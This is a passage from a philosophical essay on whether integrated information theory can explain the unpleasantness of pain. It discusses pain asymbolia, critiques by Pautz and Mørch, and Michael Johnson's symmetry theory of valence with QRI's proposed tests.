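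Nagel claims that a is positive, and his word "emphatically" suggests that it is not tiny. If someone's experiences average −2 and a is 3, the total is positive and life is worth living, even though the bad outweighs the good. But Nagel still counts the bad elements against the good ones, and he does not say that experience itself outweighs any amount of suffering. If a is 3, a life that averages −5 is not worth living.

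Lee thinks that some positive theorists might go further and consider Hell better than a similar world without consciousness. Even they could prefer a happy world to a Hell with the same Φ, but a Φ-maximiser could not.

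## How integrated information theory itself tries to explain pain

The formulas in the previous section used a number, v, for how good or bad an experience feels, but gave no way to find it. In IIT, the Φ-structure has to account for the whole experience "with no additional ingredients", as Albantakis and colleagues put it, so the theory implies that two experiences with the same structure cannot differ in how unpleasant they are. The theory's proponents have a method for finding the part of a structure that corresponds to a given quality, and have made a first guess about how it applies to pain.

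### Matching an experience part by part

Grasso and colleagues compare the method to chemistry, which explains a huge variety of compounds using a short list of elements and a few kinds of bond. A researcher begins by introspecting on some content of experience and listing its parts and the relations between them. The researcher then describes those parts and relations as causes and effects, and finally looks for a kind of wiring that would specify them. Proponents use the term "Φ-fold" for the part of a Φ-structure that corresponds to a single content, such as a sound or a location.

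The method is most developed for space, which IIT matches to grids whose distinctions each have their cause and effect over the same units. A moment in time seems to slip from now towards what has just passed, so the distinction that corresponds to it has its cause and effect over different units. For example, if C, D and E are neighbours in a one-way chain, the three together may have a cause over D and E and an effect over C and D. When the effect of one such distinction overlaps the cause of another, one moment should feel as if it comes before the other.

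This account makes testable predictions. For example, the felt present should last longer if the chain has more units. But the structures come from models. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) unfolds a one-way chain and assumes that it belongs to a larger complex.

The account of objects is less complete. A reader sees the letter "s" as both a particular shape and an instance of a general type that includes capitals and italics, while someone who can't read sees a few curved marks. Grasso and colleagues call the shape a configuration and the type a concept. They expect both to come from branching hierarchies of neurons, where some units respond only when all the features of a configuration are present and others respond to any of the alternatives that a concept covers. Tononi and Boly mention people with damage high in the visual system who can usually copy a drawing faithfully without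 understanding what it shows. This fits the account, but also any theory on which those areas help people recognise objects.

### Why colour and burning resist introspection

Someone looking at a page can attend to its left half and then to a single word, and so notice that experienced space has parts. They can also judge that red is more like orange than like blue, but they can't list any parts that make red look the way it does. The burning quality of a pain is just as hard to break into parts.

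Because IIT identifies every quality with a structure, it implies that even redness and burning have parts. Grasso and colleagues call the Φ-fold for such a quality a kernel, and the small, tightly connected group of neurons that would specify it a clique. Tononi and Boly suggest that we can't introspect on a kernel's parts because the brain may have no connections that can single out a few neurons within a clique. It does have connections that can boost a chosen patch of neurons in a grid, which lets us attend to one place.

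They therefore propose working in the opposite direction, by mapping the clique, calculating its kernel and comparing the result with what people report, such as which colours seem alike. Grasso, Juel and colleagues (2024), in *Glossary of IIT Terms*, call this "inference from a good explanation". The theory's success with space and time is supposed to justify trusting it where introspection finds no parts, but in those cases there is also less to check it against. If a calculation divided the feeling of burning into 40 parts, nobody could confirm by introspection that these were the right ones.

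### A pain in the fingertip

Tononi and Boly think that a typical pain combines several kinds of content. They divide a pain at the tip of a finger as follows:

| Part of the pain | Proposed counterpart |
|---|---|
| Burning quality | A kernel from a clique in the somatosensory cortex, which registers touch and other bodily sensations |
| Location at one fingertip | A place within the felt space that the same area specifies |
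| Lasting through the present | A flow from a one-way grid |
| Personal relevance | The concept "myself", from a conceptual hierarchy |
| Negative valence | The concept "bad", at the top of another conceptual hierarchy |
| Aversiveness | A high-level concept of an action |

Relations would bind all six into one large structure. Tononi and Boly call this a crude dissection with hypothetical counterparts. They think a full account of pain is premature, so they claim only that pain is probably a compound.

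In an endnote to the word "bad", Tononi and Boly discuss pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which patients can tell painful stimuli from other stimuli but do not experience the affective component, as if the painfulness of the pain were missing. They offer this as evidence that pain is a compound, but they do not explain in the note how a concept could make a pain feel bad.

Grasso and colleagues use the example of a bee sting, which may combine a burning quality, a location in bodily space, a duration, a negative valence and an urge to withdraw. They leave out personal relevance and do not mention a concept of badness. They also list "the painfulness of a prick" with the greenness of grass among the qualities that resist introspection, and the glossary groups pain with colour. If painfulness includes unpleasantness, the badness of pain might belong to a kernel instead of a concept. Proponents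 have not chosen between these possibilities.

Grasso and colleagues describe the account of compound experiences as an open research programme. Calculating the structures still takes too much computation to be practical, and researchers would have to compare the results with experiences that are hard to describe.

### Whether a concept of badness makes pain feel bad

In IIT, a concept is part of the experience, and its meaning is the way it feels. So by the concept "bad", Tononi and Boly don't mean a word or a judgement, such as when a patient with a numb hand knows that a cut is bad for them but feels nothing. Learning the alphabet changes how the letter A looks, and a burning sensation might likewise feel different once the concept "bad" is part of it.

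This account explains how a concept could change the way a pain feels, but not why the change is for the worse. IIT characterises a concept by the alternatives it groups together. "Bad" might group burns, nausea and insults, and "good" might group sweet tastes, warmth and praise, but both are hierarchies of the same general kind. If burns and nausea already feel bad before the concept groups them, the concept doesn't explain their badness. If they don't, we still need to know why grouping them makes them unpleasant, when grouping plates and coins as round doesn't make them unpleasant.

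Nobody has named a feature of unpleasantness that a hierarchy for "bad" would have and a hierarchy for "good" would lack. A defender could answer that identities need no further explanation, just as nobody asks why H₂O is water. But chemists can derive water's properties from its molecules, and for space, Haun and Tononi at least showed that the distinctions in a grid overlap in the same ways as places in experienced space.

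The concept "bad" also doesn't explain why some pains are worse than others. Tononi and Boly describe it as highly invariant, meaning that it stays the same across very different instances, so it would be present in both a paper cut and agony. The difference in severity would have to come from something else, perhaps the strength of the structure or the particular features the concept is attached to, just as a face is both "a face" and this particular face.

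Philosophers disagree about why pain is unpleasant. Evaluativists hold that a pain is unpleasant because it represents something happening in the body as bad for the person. Others say it is unpleasant because the person wants it to stop, and a third group says unpleasantness is a feeling in its own right. The fingertip sketch has a candidate for each view: the concept "bad" for the first, the action concept for the second, and the kernel for the third.

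*Towards Affective-Evaluativism* says that any account of the structure of unpleasant pain should identify both what makes an experience an unpleasant pain and what distinguishes one type of unpleasant pain from another. The IIT sketch does the second reasonably well, since a burn and a cramp could have different kernels, locations and durations. It can also distinguish a painful burn from the pleasant burning of chilli, which would lack the concept "bad". But for the first, it depends almost entirely on that concept, which it doesn't explain.

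### Newborns and animals

People learn the letter A, which is Tononi and Boly's clearest example of a concept. If a baby also had to learn the concept "bad", its first injection would feel sharp and have a location, but it would have no negative valence. The injection would still contribute to Φ, but the baby would not suffer. Few people would accept this conclusion, and a doctor who relied on it would be taking a serious risk.

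IIT's proponents can reply that a concept in their sense requires no learning, language or reflection. A brain could have from birth a group of neurons that responds the same way to injury, hunger and cold. Whether a newborn, a hen or a fish has such a group within its complex is then a question about anatomy. Tononi and Boly think we don't, in most cases, know enough about the relevant nervous systems to give a reliable answer about their experience.

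Whether badness is a concept or belongs to a kernel affects which animals can suffer. Suppose a fish has the right cliques but no hierarchy above them. If badness is a concept, the fish never suffers, but if it belongs to a kernel, the fish may suffer as much as a person does. An agent that tried to reduce suffering by looking for the concept "bad" could miss every animal of this kind.

A Φ-maximiser might build enormous grids. Under the concept proposal, a system that is only a grid has no concept of badness because it has no hierarchy, so its experience could not be unpleasant in the way the proposal describes. This supports the guess that such a grid would have a neutral experience, but only as far as the proposal can be trusted, and its own proponents call it premature.

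### Patients who feel pain and don't mind it

In 1928, Schilder and Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp from dull stimuli all over her body but barely reacted to pain. When examiners pricked, struck or pinched her, she never pulled her arm away with any force or tried to avoid them, according to the case report quoted in *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*. *Pain asymbolia* credits Schilder with recording eleven cases between 1928 and 1930. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the total reported to date at about 30.

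The best-known group is six stroke patients whom Berthier and colleagues described in 1988. They recognised painful stimuli as painful but did not withdraw from them, and their emotional reactions were absent or inappropriate. They also did not react to threatening gestures, and five of the six ignored verbal threats. They seemed unconcerned about this and unable to learn to protect themselves.

These cases support the claim that pain has more than one component. If a patient can have the sensation without the unpleasantness, the two are distinct. Carrothers, in *Is Pain Necessarily Unpleasant*, says the standard view is now that the pain itself, its unpleasantness and the motivation it provides have no necessary connection.

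Asymbolia is weaker evidence that the missing part is a concept of badness. Patients say they feel detached from their pain, as if it didn't matter to them. In the fingertip sketch, they may have lost the link to "myself", the concept "bad", the action concept, or all three. Their indifference to threats fits the loss of something general, such as a single concept covering many kinds of bad things. Researchers could test this by checking whether the same patients still find nausea, bitter tastes and grief unpleasant. If they do, either they have not lost a general concept of badness or unpleasantness doesn't depend on one.

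Researchers also disagree about which damage causes the condition. The neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed that damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, disconnects the areas that sense pain from those that produce emotion. But in Berthier's patients the damage often extended beyond the insula. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that no study had replicated the finding for the insula, and describes a patient who still felt the emotional side of pain despite extensive damage to the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala on both sides. This case is hard to reconcile with the view in *Pain Perception and Modulation* that damage to the anterior cingulate cortex reduces the unpleasantness of pain but leaves the sensation intact. Researchers therefore do not yet know which neurons to include when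 calculating the Φ-fold for "bad".

### Why similarity cannot separate pleasure from pain

A complete theory of consciousness would let a scientist who knew every physical fact about an unfamiliar creature work out exactly what it experiences. Pautz (2019), in *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, uses this example to argue that IIT is far from complete.

He criticises an earlier version of the theory, which held that an experience corresponds to a shape in an abstract space with a huge number of dimensions. As he reads it, the theory offered only one principle for getting from shapes to experiences, which was that similar shapes go with similar experiences. If Karl's first shape is more like his second than his third, his first experience is more like his second than his third. But we can't tell from this whether Karl is seeing shades of red, seeing shades of green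 or smelling something. People hear a tone as roughly twice as loud when it becomes 10 decibels more intense, and no comparable fact about the degree of Karl's experiences would follow from similarity alone.

The problem is especially clear for valence. Suppose three experiences differ only in valence, with values of −2, −3 and −7 on the invented scale from −10 to +10. The differences between them are 1, 4 and 5. Reversing every sign gives +2, +3 and +7, and adding 5 to the original values gives +3, +2 and −2. The differences are the same in all three cases:

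|v₁ − v₂| = |(−v₁) − (−v₂)| = |(v₁ + 5) − (v₂ + 5)|

So even exact measurements of how similar the three experiences are would not show which ones are good or where the neutral point is. The same measurements would fit three pains, three pleasures, or two pleasures and a pain.

A theorist could avoid this by writing a separate law for every experience, with one law matching a structure to a mild burn and another matching a different structure to a severe one. Pautz grants that this would be complete but finds it hard to believe, because experiences vary along dimensions such as intensity, and a few general laws should cover them.

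IIT's proponents have since partly answered Pautz. If a grid's distinctions have the structure of experienced space, a scientist could infer that Karl has a spatial experience, not merely that two of his experiences are alike. The proponents also use the overlaps between distinctions to account for how a colour and a shape belong to one object, as Pautz had asked. But they have proposed no general law for the badness or intensity of pain.

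Ordinary neuroscience has made more progress on intensity. Pautz cites a brain-imaging study in which activity in many cortical areas rose in proportion to the felt intensity of painful heat, and another in which activity in one somatosensory area closely matched people's ratings of pain from a laser. Neither study used a Φ-structure. But pain asymbolia suggests that the intensity of the sensation and its unpleasantness can vary independently, so these studies don't provide a measure of valence either.

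### Pain as a power to cause avoidance

A different approach would start from what pain does. In *Phenomenal Powers*, the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that some feelings necessitate their effects because of how they feel. On her view, pain makes anyone who feels it try to avoid it because it feels bad. She argues that we cannot conceive of pain, feeling as it does, necessitating the opposite effect. She also thinks that someone who felt pain for the first time could predict, without having observed any earlier cases, that they would try to avoid it, and could explain why without citing a law of nature.

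Mørch gives another argument, based on evolution, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*. Suffocation, hunger and burning are painful, while eating and breathing are pleasant. If feelings had no physical effects, natural selection could not favour animals for having the right ones, and the match between what feels bad and what harms an animal would look like luck. The match would still need explaining if feelings had effects but pain could just as easily have made animals seek things out, because evolution might then have made burning pleasant and eating painful, with the same behaviour. The match makes sense if feeling bad is what drives avoidance.

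Perhaps the badness of pain is whichever part of the Φ-structure makes the person try to get away. This looks like a natural addition to IIT, which already identifies experience with causal power. On this view, negative valence would direct the person towards escape, which a concept labelled "bad" does not do.

However, the two kinds of causal power are different. IIT counts only causes and effects within the complex, and pulling a hand off a stove involves muscles outside it. Mørch's claim is about trying, which could happen inside the complex, so a paralysed person in pain is not a counterexample. But the effects in a Φ-structure are states of units, such as on or off, and nothing in the formalism marks one pattern as an attempt to escape and another as an attempt to continue. Barrett and colleagues also stress that IIT's cause–effect structure consists of informational relationships between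 the past, present and future states of the parts, not the network of physical interactions among them.

Mørch holds that people avoid pain because it feels bad. Defining badness as whatever leads to avoidance would also reverse that explanation. IIT would then have a functional theory of valence, one that explains valence by its role in behaviour. This would conflict with IIT's claim that an experience is a structure and not a function.

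The philosopher Philip Goff raises a further difficulty for Mørch. He discusses the thesis that attending to a pain shows you what is essential to feeling that way. The thesis is a problem for her because introspection does not seem to show that conscious states are essentially causal, and Goff criticises her response. IIT's proponents can answer this more easily than Mørch can, because they already hold that introspection misses much of an experience's structure and can say that it misses the causal nature of pain too. But they then can't use how pain feels as evidence that it has the power to cause avoidance.

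### What a valence function would have to deliver

To read valence from a Φ-structure, one needs a function that takes the structure as its input and gives a positive or negative number. It would have to meet several demands:

- It must have a meaningful zero, so that a neutral experience scores zero however much Φ it has.
- It must give degrees that we can compare across people and species. An agent that adds up valence needs to know whether one agony outweighs a hundred headaches, which a mere ranking would not show.
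- It must use only the structure. Renaming the units cannot change the answer, and writing "bad" next to a neuron in a diagram gives the function nothing to work with.
- It must handle mixed experiences, such as nostalgia or an exhausting but enjoyable run, either by combining the parts or by explaining why the whole has a single valence.
- It must apply to newborns, animals and grids, including those with no concept of badness.

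It is also unclear whether the strength of the structure should matter. In Kleiner and Tull's mathematics, the intensity of an experience can double while its quality stays the same. Under a valence function that used only the quality, both versions would be equally bad, but under one that used the complete experience, the more intense version could be twice as bad.

The simplest function that fits the fingertip sketch would add up the strengths of everything that the concept "good" is part of and subtract the strengths of everything that "bad" is part of. If the totals were 4 and 10, the valence would be −6. This function would need a way to recognise the two concepts from their structure, and nobody has one. The number of possible relations also grows so fast with the size of a hierarchy that a slightly larger one for "bad" might make the same burn billions of times worse.

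Nobody could calculate even this function for a person, because Φ has no definite value for a brain. A toy model of the fingertip pain would also be too large to compute. If each of its six parts needed only eight units, the number in Haun and Tononi's model of space, the system would have 48 units and about 281 trillion subsets to test for distinctions, even before counting relations. Mayner and colleagues could not fully unfold a system of 13 units.

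If faster methods made the calculation possible, researchers could compare the function's results with people's reports of how they feel. Grasso and colleagues describe a suitable experiment, in which researchers would alter the structure while keeping neural activity and behaviour comparable, and see whether the experience changes. For pain, researchers might weaken the connections in the supposed hierarchy for "bad" and ask whether the burning still hurts as much. A success would support the function for adults who can describe their pain. It would be much weaker evidence about a fish, and weaker still about the large grids that a Φ-maximiser might build, which can't report anything and may have no hierarchy to alter.

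Some of these difficulties arise because the sketch locates badness in one part of the structure. If valence depended instead on a property of the whole structure, such as its symmetry, researchers would not have to find a concept of badness, and the function could apply to a creature without concepts.

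## The symmetry theory of valence

The philosopher Michael Johnson proposed the symmetry theory of valence in *Principia Qualia* (2016). According to the theory, if a mathematical object captures everything about an experience, the symmetry of the whole object corresponds to how pleasant the experience is.

The book inspired the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), which Johnson co-founded two years later and has since left. Closer To Truth's *QRI's State-Space, Qualia Formalism, Valence Realism* describes the institute as a nonprofit that takes its own approach to the science of consciousness.

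### What Johnson took from IIT

Johnson turned to IIT because he found the neuroscience of pleasure unsatisfying. Neuroscientists had evidence that how much people want something can differ from how much they like it. People with a drug addiction may crave a drug they hardly enjoy, while advanced meditators can deeply enjoy a state in which they want very little. Neuroscientists had also found brain regions that contribute to pleasure, but *PrincipiaQualia*, QRI's online summary of the book, quotes Johnson as saying that nobody knew what makes a region a pleasure centre. He wanted a law that would hold for every conscious system, as the laws of electromagnetism do for both lightning and magnets.

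IIT was the leading theory of this kind, and Johnson adopted its goal of building a mathematical object that matches an experience exactly, but not its formula for Φ. He complained that nobody had derived the formula from the theory's postulates and that it had changed with every version. He also cited Aaronson's expander graph. He thought IIT left it unclear which description of a physical system should go into the calculation, since a map of which neurons are firing is only one option.

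In Johnson's view, a complete theory of consciousness has to solve eight problems, of which IIT addresses about five. One of the eight, the translation problem, is to match the properties of the mathematical object that represents an experience to the features of that experience. For a toothache, this would include finding which property of the Φ-structure corresponds to its unpleasantness.

### From three principles to symmetry

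Johnson bases his search for valence on three principles:

- Qualia formalism: for every experience there is a mathematical object that matches it feature for feature. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.)
- Qualia structuralism: this object has a rich structure, probably including a geometry.
- Valence realism: how good or bad an experience feels is a definite fact that one could in principle measure.

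IIT's proponents already accept something like the first two. Johnson defends valence realism by arguing that people behave as if some experiences really are better than others, even when the differences are very small. But people might behave much the same way if experiences were good in several respects that have no common scale.

Johnson then suggests that valence is a global property, because a mood affects a whole experience, whereas a patch of green occupies only part of it. Valence also seems simple, important and not made of other qualities. If the mathematical object matches the experience, he reasons, the property of the object that corresponds to valence should have these four characteristics too.

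The symmetry theory treats valence as a property of the whole experience, whereas IIT's proponents started with a pain in a fingertip and divided it into six parts. The two approaches could both be right, since a pain might have many parts while its unpleasantness is a property of the whole experience. But someone can enjoy a concert while their feet hurt, which suggests that valence is at least partly local.

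Several properties would fit Johnson's description, so he looks for further clues, including pleasures that evolution doesn't obviously explain. If an animal enjoys something much more than its reproductive benefit would predict, that thing may be acting on valence directly. His main example is music. Infants of two and four months already respond to how consonant a sound is. Some animals prefer music to silence if its pitch and tempo suit their hearing. Hearing two favourite songs at once feels worse than hearing one.

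Johnson concludes that pleasure probably corresponds to some kind of regularity, harmony or elegance, and he chooses symmetry partly because it is important in physics. He admits that the clues are not enough to deduce this. Some also have other explanations. For example, consonant sounds may please infants because human voices contain frequencies with the same simple ratios.

### Counting symmetries

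A symmetry of an object is a way of rearranging it that leaves it the same. A square has eight, because you can turn it to four positions and flip it about four lines. A ring of n identical units, each with equal two-way connections to its neighbours, has n rotations and n reflections, which makes 2n symmetries. The table shows how the number of symmetries varies for networks of six units.

| Six units | Symmetries |
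|---|---|
| Ring, all units in the same state | 12 |
| Ring, one unit in a different state | 2 |
| Every unit equally connected to every other | 720 |
| No connections at all | 720 |
| Irregular network | possibly only 1 |

An irregular network has only one symmetry, which leaves every unit where it is. A fully connected network and an unconnected one of the same size have the same number of symmetries, because in both any unit can swap places with any other. Symmetry alone therefore doesn't show whether a set of units has a unified experience.

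These networks illustrate the arithmetic, but Johnson's hypothesis concerns the object that describes the experience, not the wiring. If that object is a Φ-structure, a symmetry is a way of exchanging its distinctions that preserves all their strengths and relations. A person's Φ-structure depends on the current state of their brain, so it changes between a cheerful morning and a miserable afternoon, while their wiring hardly changes. Johnson expects symmetrical sights and sounds often to produce symmetrical experiences, but his hypothesis is not about symmetry in what a person sees or hears.

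Johnson restated the theory in a shorter 2023 paper, *Qualia Formalism and a Symmetry Theory of Valence*. In a passage that QRI quotes, he says the standard measure should be the size of the object's symmetry group, which is the number of its symmetries, though nobody may be able to calculate this exactly for the foreseeable future. Adding a single point in the wrong place can destroy an object's symmetries, but adding a point can also add dimensions, which allow more kinds of symmetry. He doesn't know which effect would be stronger in something as complex as a human mind.

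The measure also changes too abruptly. If one connection in the six-unit ring becomes 1 per cent weaker than the others, the number of symmetries falls from 12 to 2. A slight change in an experience doesn't normally remove most of its pleasure. A usable measure would have to take near-symmetry into account, and Johnson suggests alternatives, including how compressible a description of the object is. But compressibility is not quite the same as symmetry, since a short program can print a million digits of π even though the digits have no repeating pattern.

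Like Φ, the number of symmetries has no sign. It is never below 1, so it can't by itself represent pain as the opposite of pleasure. To address this, Johnson divides experiences into three kinds, with symmetry corresponding to pleasure, asymmetry to a neutral state, and antisymmetry to pain. But he chose not to develop a formal account of negative valence in the book because he worried that it could be an information hazard, meaning knowledge that helps people do harm. That may have been responsible, but a theory of suffering needs such an account.

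### Which object has to be symmetrical

The same information can take more or less symmetrical forms. Doubling the width of a square gives a rectangle, which has four symmetries instead of eight. No information is lost, because anyone who knows the width was doubled can recover the square. So if theorists could choose freely how to represent an experience, they could make its symmetry, and therefore its supposed valence, almost anything they liked.

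QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* acknowledges the problem. It says a complete theory has two parts: a function that turns brain data into an object, and an interpreter that reads the properties of the experience from that object. Infinitely many such pairs would give the same readings from different objects, so the symmetry theory would be ill defined if all of them were equally acceptable. QRI suggests preferring the pair with the simplest function. It also reports Johnson's 2024 remark that the choice may eventually become trivial, because the right object could turn out to be the ordinary physical description of whatever in the brain is conscious.

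If Johnson's remark is correct, the symmetry theory may not apply to Φ-structures at all. A Φ-structure is not the physical description of a brain, since getting from one to the other takes an enormous calculation. QRI thinks that plausible candidates are unlikely to differ much in symmetry, but even a simple change, such as stretching a square into a rectangle, can halve the number of symmetries.

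QRI also presents the theory as a law of nature that holds for every conscious system, so a single clearly pleasant experience represented by an asymmetrical mathematical object would refute it. But nobody can currently produce the mathematical object for any experience.

### Consonance, dissonance and noise

In *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview*, QRI researcher Gómez-Emilsson (2020) proposes looking for signs of symmetry in brain activity, which is measurable. He uses musical sound as his model.

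A piano string vibrating at 200 hertz (200 times a second) also vibrates more faintly at 400, 600, 800 hertz and so on. The note an octave higher vibrates at 400, 800 and 1,200 hertz, which all coincide with vibrations in the lower note. A note one semitone higher starts at about 212 hertz, so its lowest vibration drifts in and out of step with the first note's 12 times a second, and listeners hear this beating as roughness. Gómez-Emilsson regards beating as a break in the symmetry of the sound wave.

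He therefore expects brain activity to contain three ingredients, which correspond to Johnson's three kinds of experience:

| Ingredient | Example in sound | Johnson's term | Expected valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consonance | Major chord | Symmetry | Positive |
| Dissonance | Nails on a chalkboard | Antisymmetry | Negative |
| Noise | White noise | Asymmetry | Neutral |

A single experience can contain all three at different frequencies. Gómez-Emilsson gives the example of someone who is enjoying a concert but needs the toilet and has just been through a break-up. He thinks this mixture still has an overall valence, since the person can say whether they are having a good time.

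To apply this to the brain, Gómez-Emilsson uses work by the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy, who describes brain activity as a combination of waves whose shapes depend on the brain's wiring, much as the notes of a guitar string depend on its length. His method compares these waves in pairs and adds up the consonance, dissonance and noise between them.

Consonance is hard to measure because the common test, whether two notes' frequencies form a simple ratio such as 2:3, can give different results for nearly identical sounds. Notes of 200 and 300 hertz pass the test. If the lower note rises to 200.1 hertz, the ratio becomes 667:1000, which is not simple, although the sound has barely changed. Researchers have developed measures that change smoothly with frequency, and Johnson cites one of them.

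Gómez-Emilsson also develops an idea from Johnson's book to explain the brain's pleasure centres. In a large network where units connect only to their neighbours, activity tends to synchronise in patches. A few long-distance connections can let the whole network synchronise. He thinks pleasure centres work like these connections. If he is right, stimulating a pleasure centre should not feel good when something prevents the rest of the brain from synchronising, and large-scale harmony should feel good even when the pleasure centres are inactive.

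In his account, bliss and agony can have very similar structures. He says that the most blissful visions people have on the drug DMT are perfectly repeating patterns such as honeycombs, while the most unpleasant are honeycombs with slight mismatches. Both take little information to describe, whereas a state close to white noise takes a great deal. He expects such a state to feel like almost nothing in particular.

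This creates a problem for any measure based on compression. Johnson predicted that more pleasant brain states would be more compressible, other things being equal. But if the worst states are also highly regular, high compressibility would show that an experience is extreme, but not whether it is good or bad. For example, a person who can think of nothing except a throbbing toe may have a very simple but unpleasant experience.

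### Whether bliss lowers Φ

Johnson claims that if one tries to maximise symmetry in a system, Φ drops very rapidly. He argues that a fully symmetrical system has no room for the complexity that integrated information requires. He thinks this fits the way time seems to shrink when people are absorbed in something pleasant.

If he is right, a Φ-maximiser would take no account of bliss and would also tend to prevent it. Suppose a meditator can enter a blissful state with a Φ of 100 or stay in an ordinary one with a Φ of 400 (both numbers are invented). The maximiser would keep the meditator in the ordinary state.

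On Gómez-Emilsson's account, the best and worst experiences both contain little information. If we also assume that Φ falls with information content, a Φ-maximiser would avoid both and favour complex, mixed or neutral experiences.

Johnson made his claim about Φ before IIT 4.0, and it does not hold for every system under the current definition. Two units can have full symmetry with or without Φ. If both are on and each copies the other's last state, they are interchangeable, so the pair has every symmetry that two units can have. Each unit specifies a distinction of strength 1, and the distinction's cause and effect overlap, which adds a relation of strength 1 for each. The pair as a whole adds nothing, so Φ is 4. If each unit copies its own last state instead, the two are still interchangeable, but neither affects the other, so they don't form a complex and the pair has no Φ.

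Larger systems show the same pattern. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's calculations favoured regular, grid-like networks, and Mayeux's circle of 40 units reaches a Φ above 10⁴⁶ when every unit is on. Rotating the circle by any number of places changes neither its connections nor its state. IIT's formulas don't depend on which unit is which, so the circle's Φ-structure should have at least these 40 rotational symmetries.

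Johnson could reply that the circle is still far from fully symmetrical, because its 40 symmetries are a tiny fraction of the roughly 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways of rearranging 40 units. His claim may be true of large systems that are close to fully symmetrical. But raising symmetry doesn't always lower Φ, and over part of the range the two may rise together.

If pleasantness is symmetry, the large grid that a Φ-maximiser might build might have a blissful experience, because every place in that experience would be like every other. The best guess earlier was that such a grid would have a vast but neutral experience of empty space. Gómez-Emilsson describes one of the jhanas, a series of deeply absorbed meditative states, as an experience of perfectly smooth, boundless space, and says that people find these states blissful. A Φ-maximiser that built grids could then produce an enormous amount of bliss by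 accident.

The amount of bliss would depend on details that seem irrelevant. A square grid of a million units has eight symmetries, the same as a plain square. Connecting its opposite edges, so that it wraps around, gives it eight million. This change seems unlikely to make the experience a million times more pleasant.

Johnson himself does not propose maximising symmetry alone. He says that what people usually mean by happiness or suffering, the aspect that matters morally, is

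hedonic status = valence × intensity × consciousness

A perfectly symmetrical object with no consciousness has a hedonic status of zero. If bliss lowers Φ, a less than perfect pleasure may have the highest hedonic status. For example, with intensity fixed at 1 and Φ as the measure of consciousness, a valence of +8 and a Φ of 100 give 800, while a valence of +4 and a Φ of 400 give 1,600.

Johnson also describes hedonic status as a location in a space with these three dimensions. This differs from multiplying the three values, because experiences with the values (+2, 3, 4) and (+4, 3, 2) are at different locations but have the same product, 24. An agent that has to rank outcomes needs the product, or some other rule for turning three numbers into one.

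### Evidence and proposed tests

Johnson proposed three tests in 2016. They all assume that symmetry in brain activity roughly matches symmetry in the object that describes the experience. He also assumes that the symmetry appears at almost every scale, so that measuring a small part of the brain could be enough.

Johnson's simplest test is to check whether more pleasant brain states are more compressible, controlling for how conscious the person is. Another test uses magnetic pulses to stimulate the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, at several low frequencies. One version would use frequencies in simple ratios, such as 1, 2, 4 and 6 hertz, and the other would shift each slightly, to 1.01, 2.01, 3.98 and 6.02. Johnson predicts that the first will feel significantly more pleasant. The shifts may be too small for a fair test. Twice 1.01 is 2.02, only 0.01 hertz from 2.01, so those two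 rhythms would take 100 seconds to drift out of step and back.

The third test uses a commercial earpiece that stimulates the vagus nerve, which connects the brain and the body, in time with music. Johnson predicts that harmonious music with synchronised stimulation will feel best, the same music with dissonant stimulation worse, and dissonant noise with dissonant stimulation awful. The useful comparisons keep the music the same, because we already know that people prefer music to noise.

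The evidence that Gómez-Emilsson presented in 2020 came mostly from studies that other researchers had done for their own purposes. The result he found most striking is from a 2019 study by Paul Dennison, who recorded electrical activity at the scalp during the first and second jhanas. The recordings contained a clean rhythm at 5.6 hertz and another at 11.23 hertz, almost exactly double. Gómez-Emilsson says that this would be very surprising without the symmetry theory. But any repeating wave that isn't a pure sine wave contains components at multiples of its basic frequency, so the faster rhythm may reflect only the shape of the slower one.

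He also cites recordings from people who had taken 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic, in which activity in different parts of the brain was unusually coherent. He concedes that coherence alone doesn't indicate pleasure, because half the channels could share one frequency and the other half a slightly different one, which might produce maximal dissonance. People describe the drug as giving them either the best or the worst experience of their lives, so researchers would need to compare recordings of good and bad experiences on it.

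QRI had not yet finished its own test. Gómez-Emilsson predicted that Atasoy's brain waves would be consonant in very pleasant states. He also predicted that SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant that can blunt emotions, would make the waves noisier, with less consonance and less dissonance. He said that a positive result would validate the theory but that a negative one would not invalidate it, because symmetry could show up in other ways.

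This is partly justified, since the waves are only an indirect sign of the object that the theory describes. But that would make a positive result weak evidence too. Critics have asked for a more direct test, in which people in a scanner say how they feel and researchers check whether the dissonance score matches their answers. QRI's recommended further reading on the theory consists of two written overviews, a talk and a video about symmetry in physics, and includes no report of such an experiment.

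Even a strong correlation would not show whether symmetry is pleasure or only accompanies it. QRI's *Why we seek out pleasure* sets out a related hypothesis, the symmetry theory of homeostatic regulation, that different kinds of dissonance in the brain drive different kinds of behaviour. Brains might work towards harmony because stable patterns are useful, and pleasure might be some other property that usually comes with achieving it. Johnson accepts that the hypothesis about regulation could be true even if the symmetry theory of valence is false.

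### Objections and replies

Critics have questioned whether brains or experiences have any symmetries to count. A mirror running from ear to ear through the middle of the brain would map the frontal lobes onto the visual areas at the back, which have different connections. There is also no obvious way to rearrange the contents of a thought about lunch and end up with the same thought. If a normal experience has only the trivial symmetry, which leaves everything in place, then bliss and agony both score 1, and the theory, like Φ, can't distinguish them.

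Johnson replies that the theory concerns the mathematical representation of the experience, not the anatomy of the brain. He expects the right measure of symmetry to become obvious once researchers know what kind of object represents an experience. He concedes that until then his formalism depends on something that doesn't yet exist. His reply answers the point about the mirror but gives no example of a symmetry in an experience.

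Another objection is that the theory implies uniform objects such as rocks are happy. Johnson multiplies valence by intensity and consciousness, so a rock without consciousness scores zero however symmetrical it is. The objection is stronger when applied to conscious systems with simple, uniform experiences. Many people value variety and interest, and they might see a future full of identical, perfectly symmetrical minds as a great loss. Johnson has since said that he doesn't regard maximising pleasure as a practical ethics and now favours virtue ethics.

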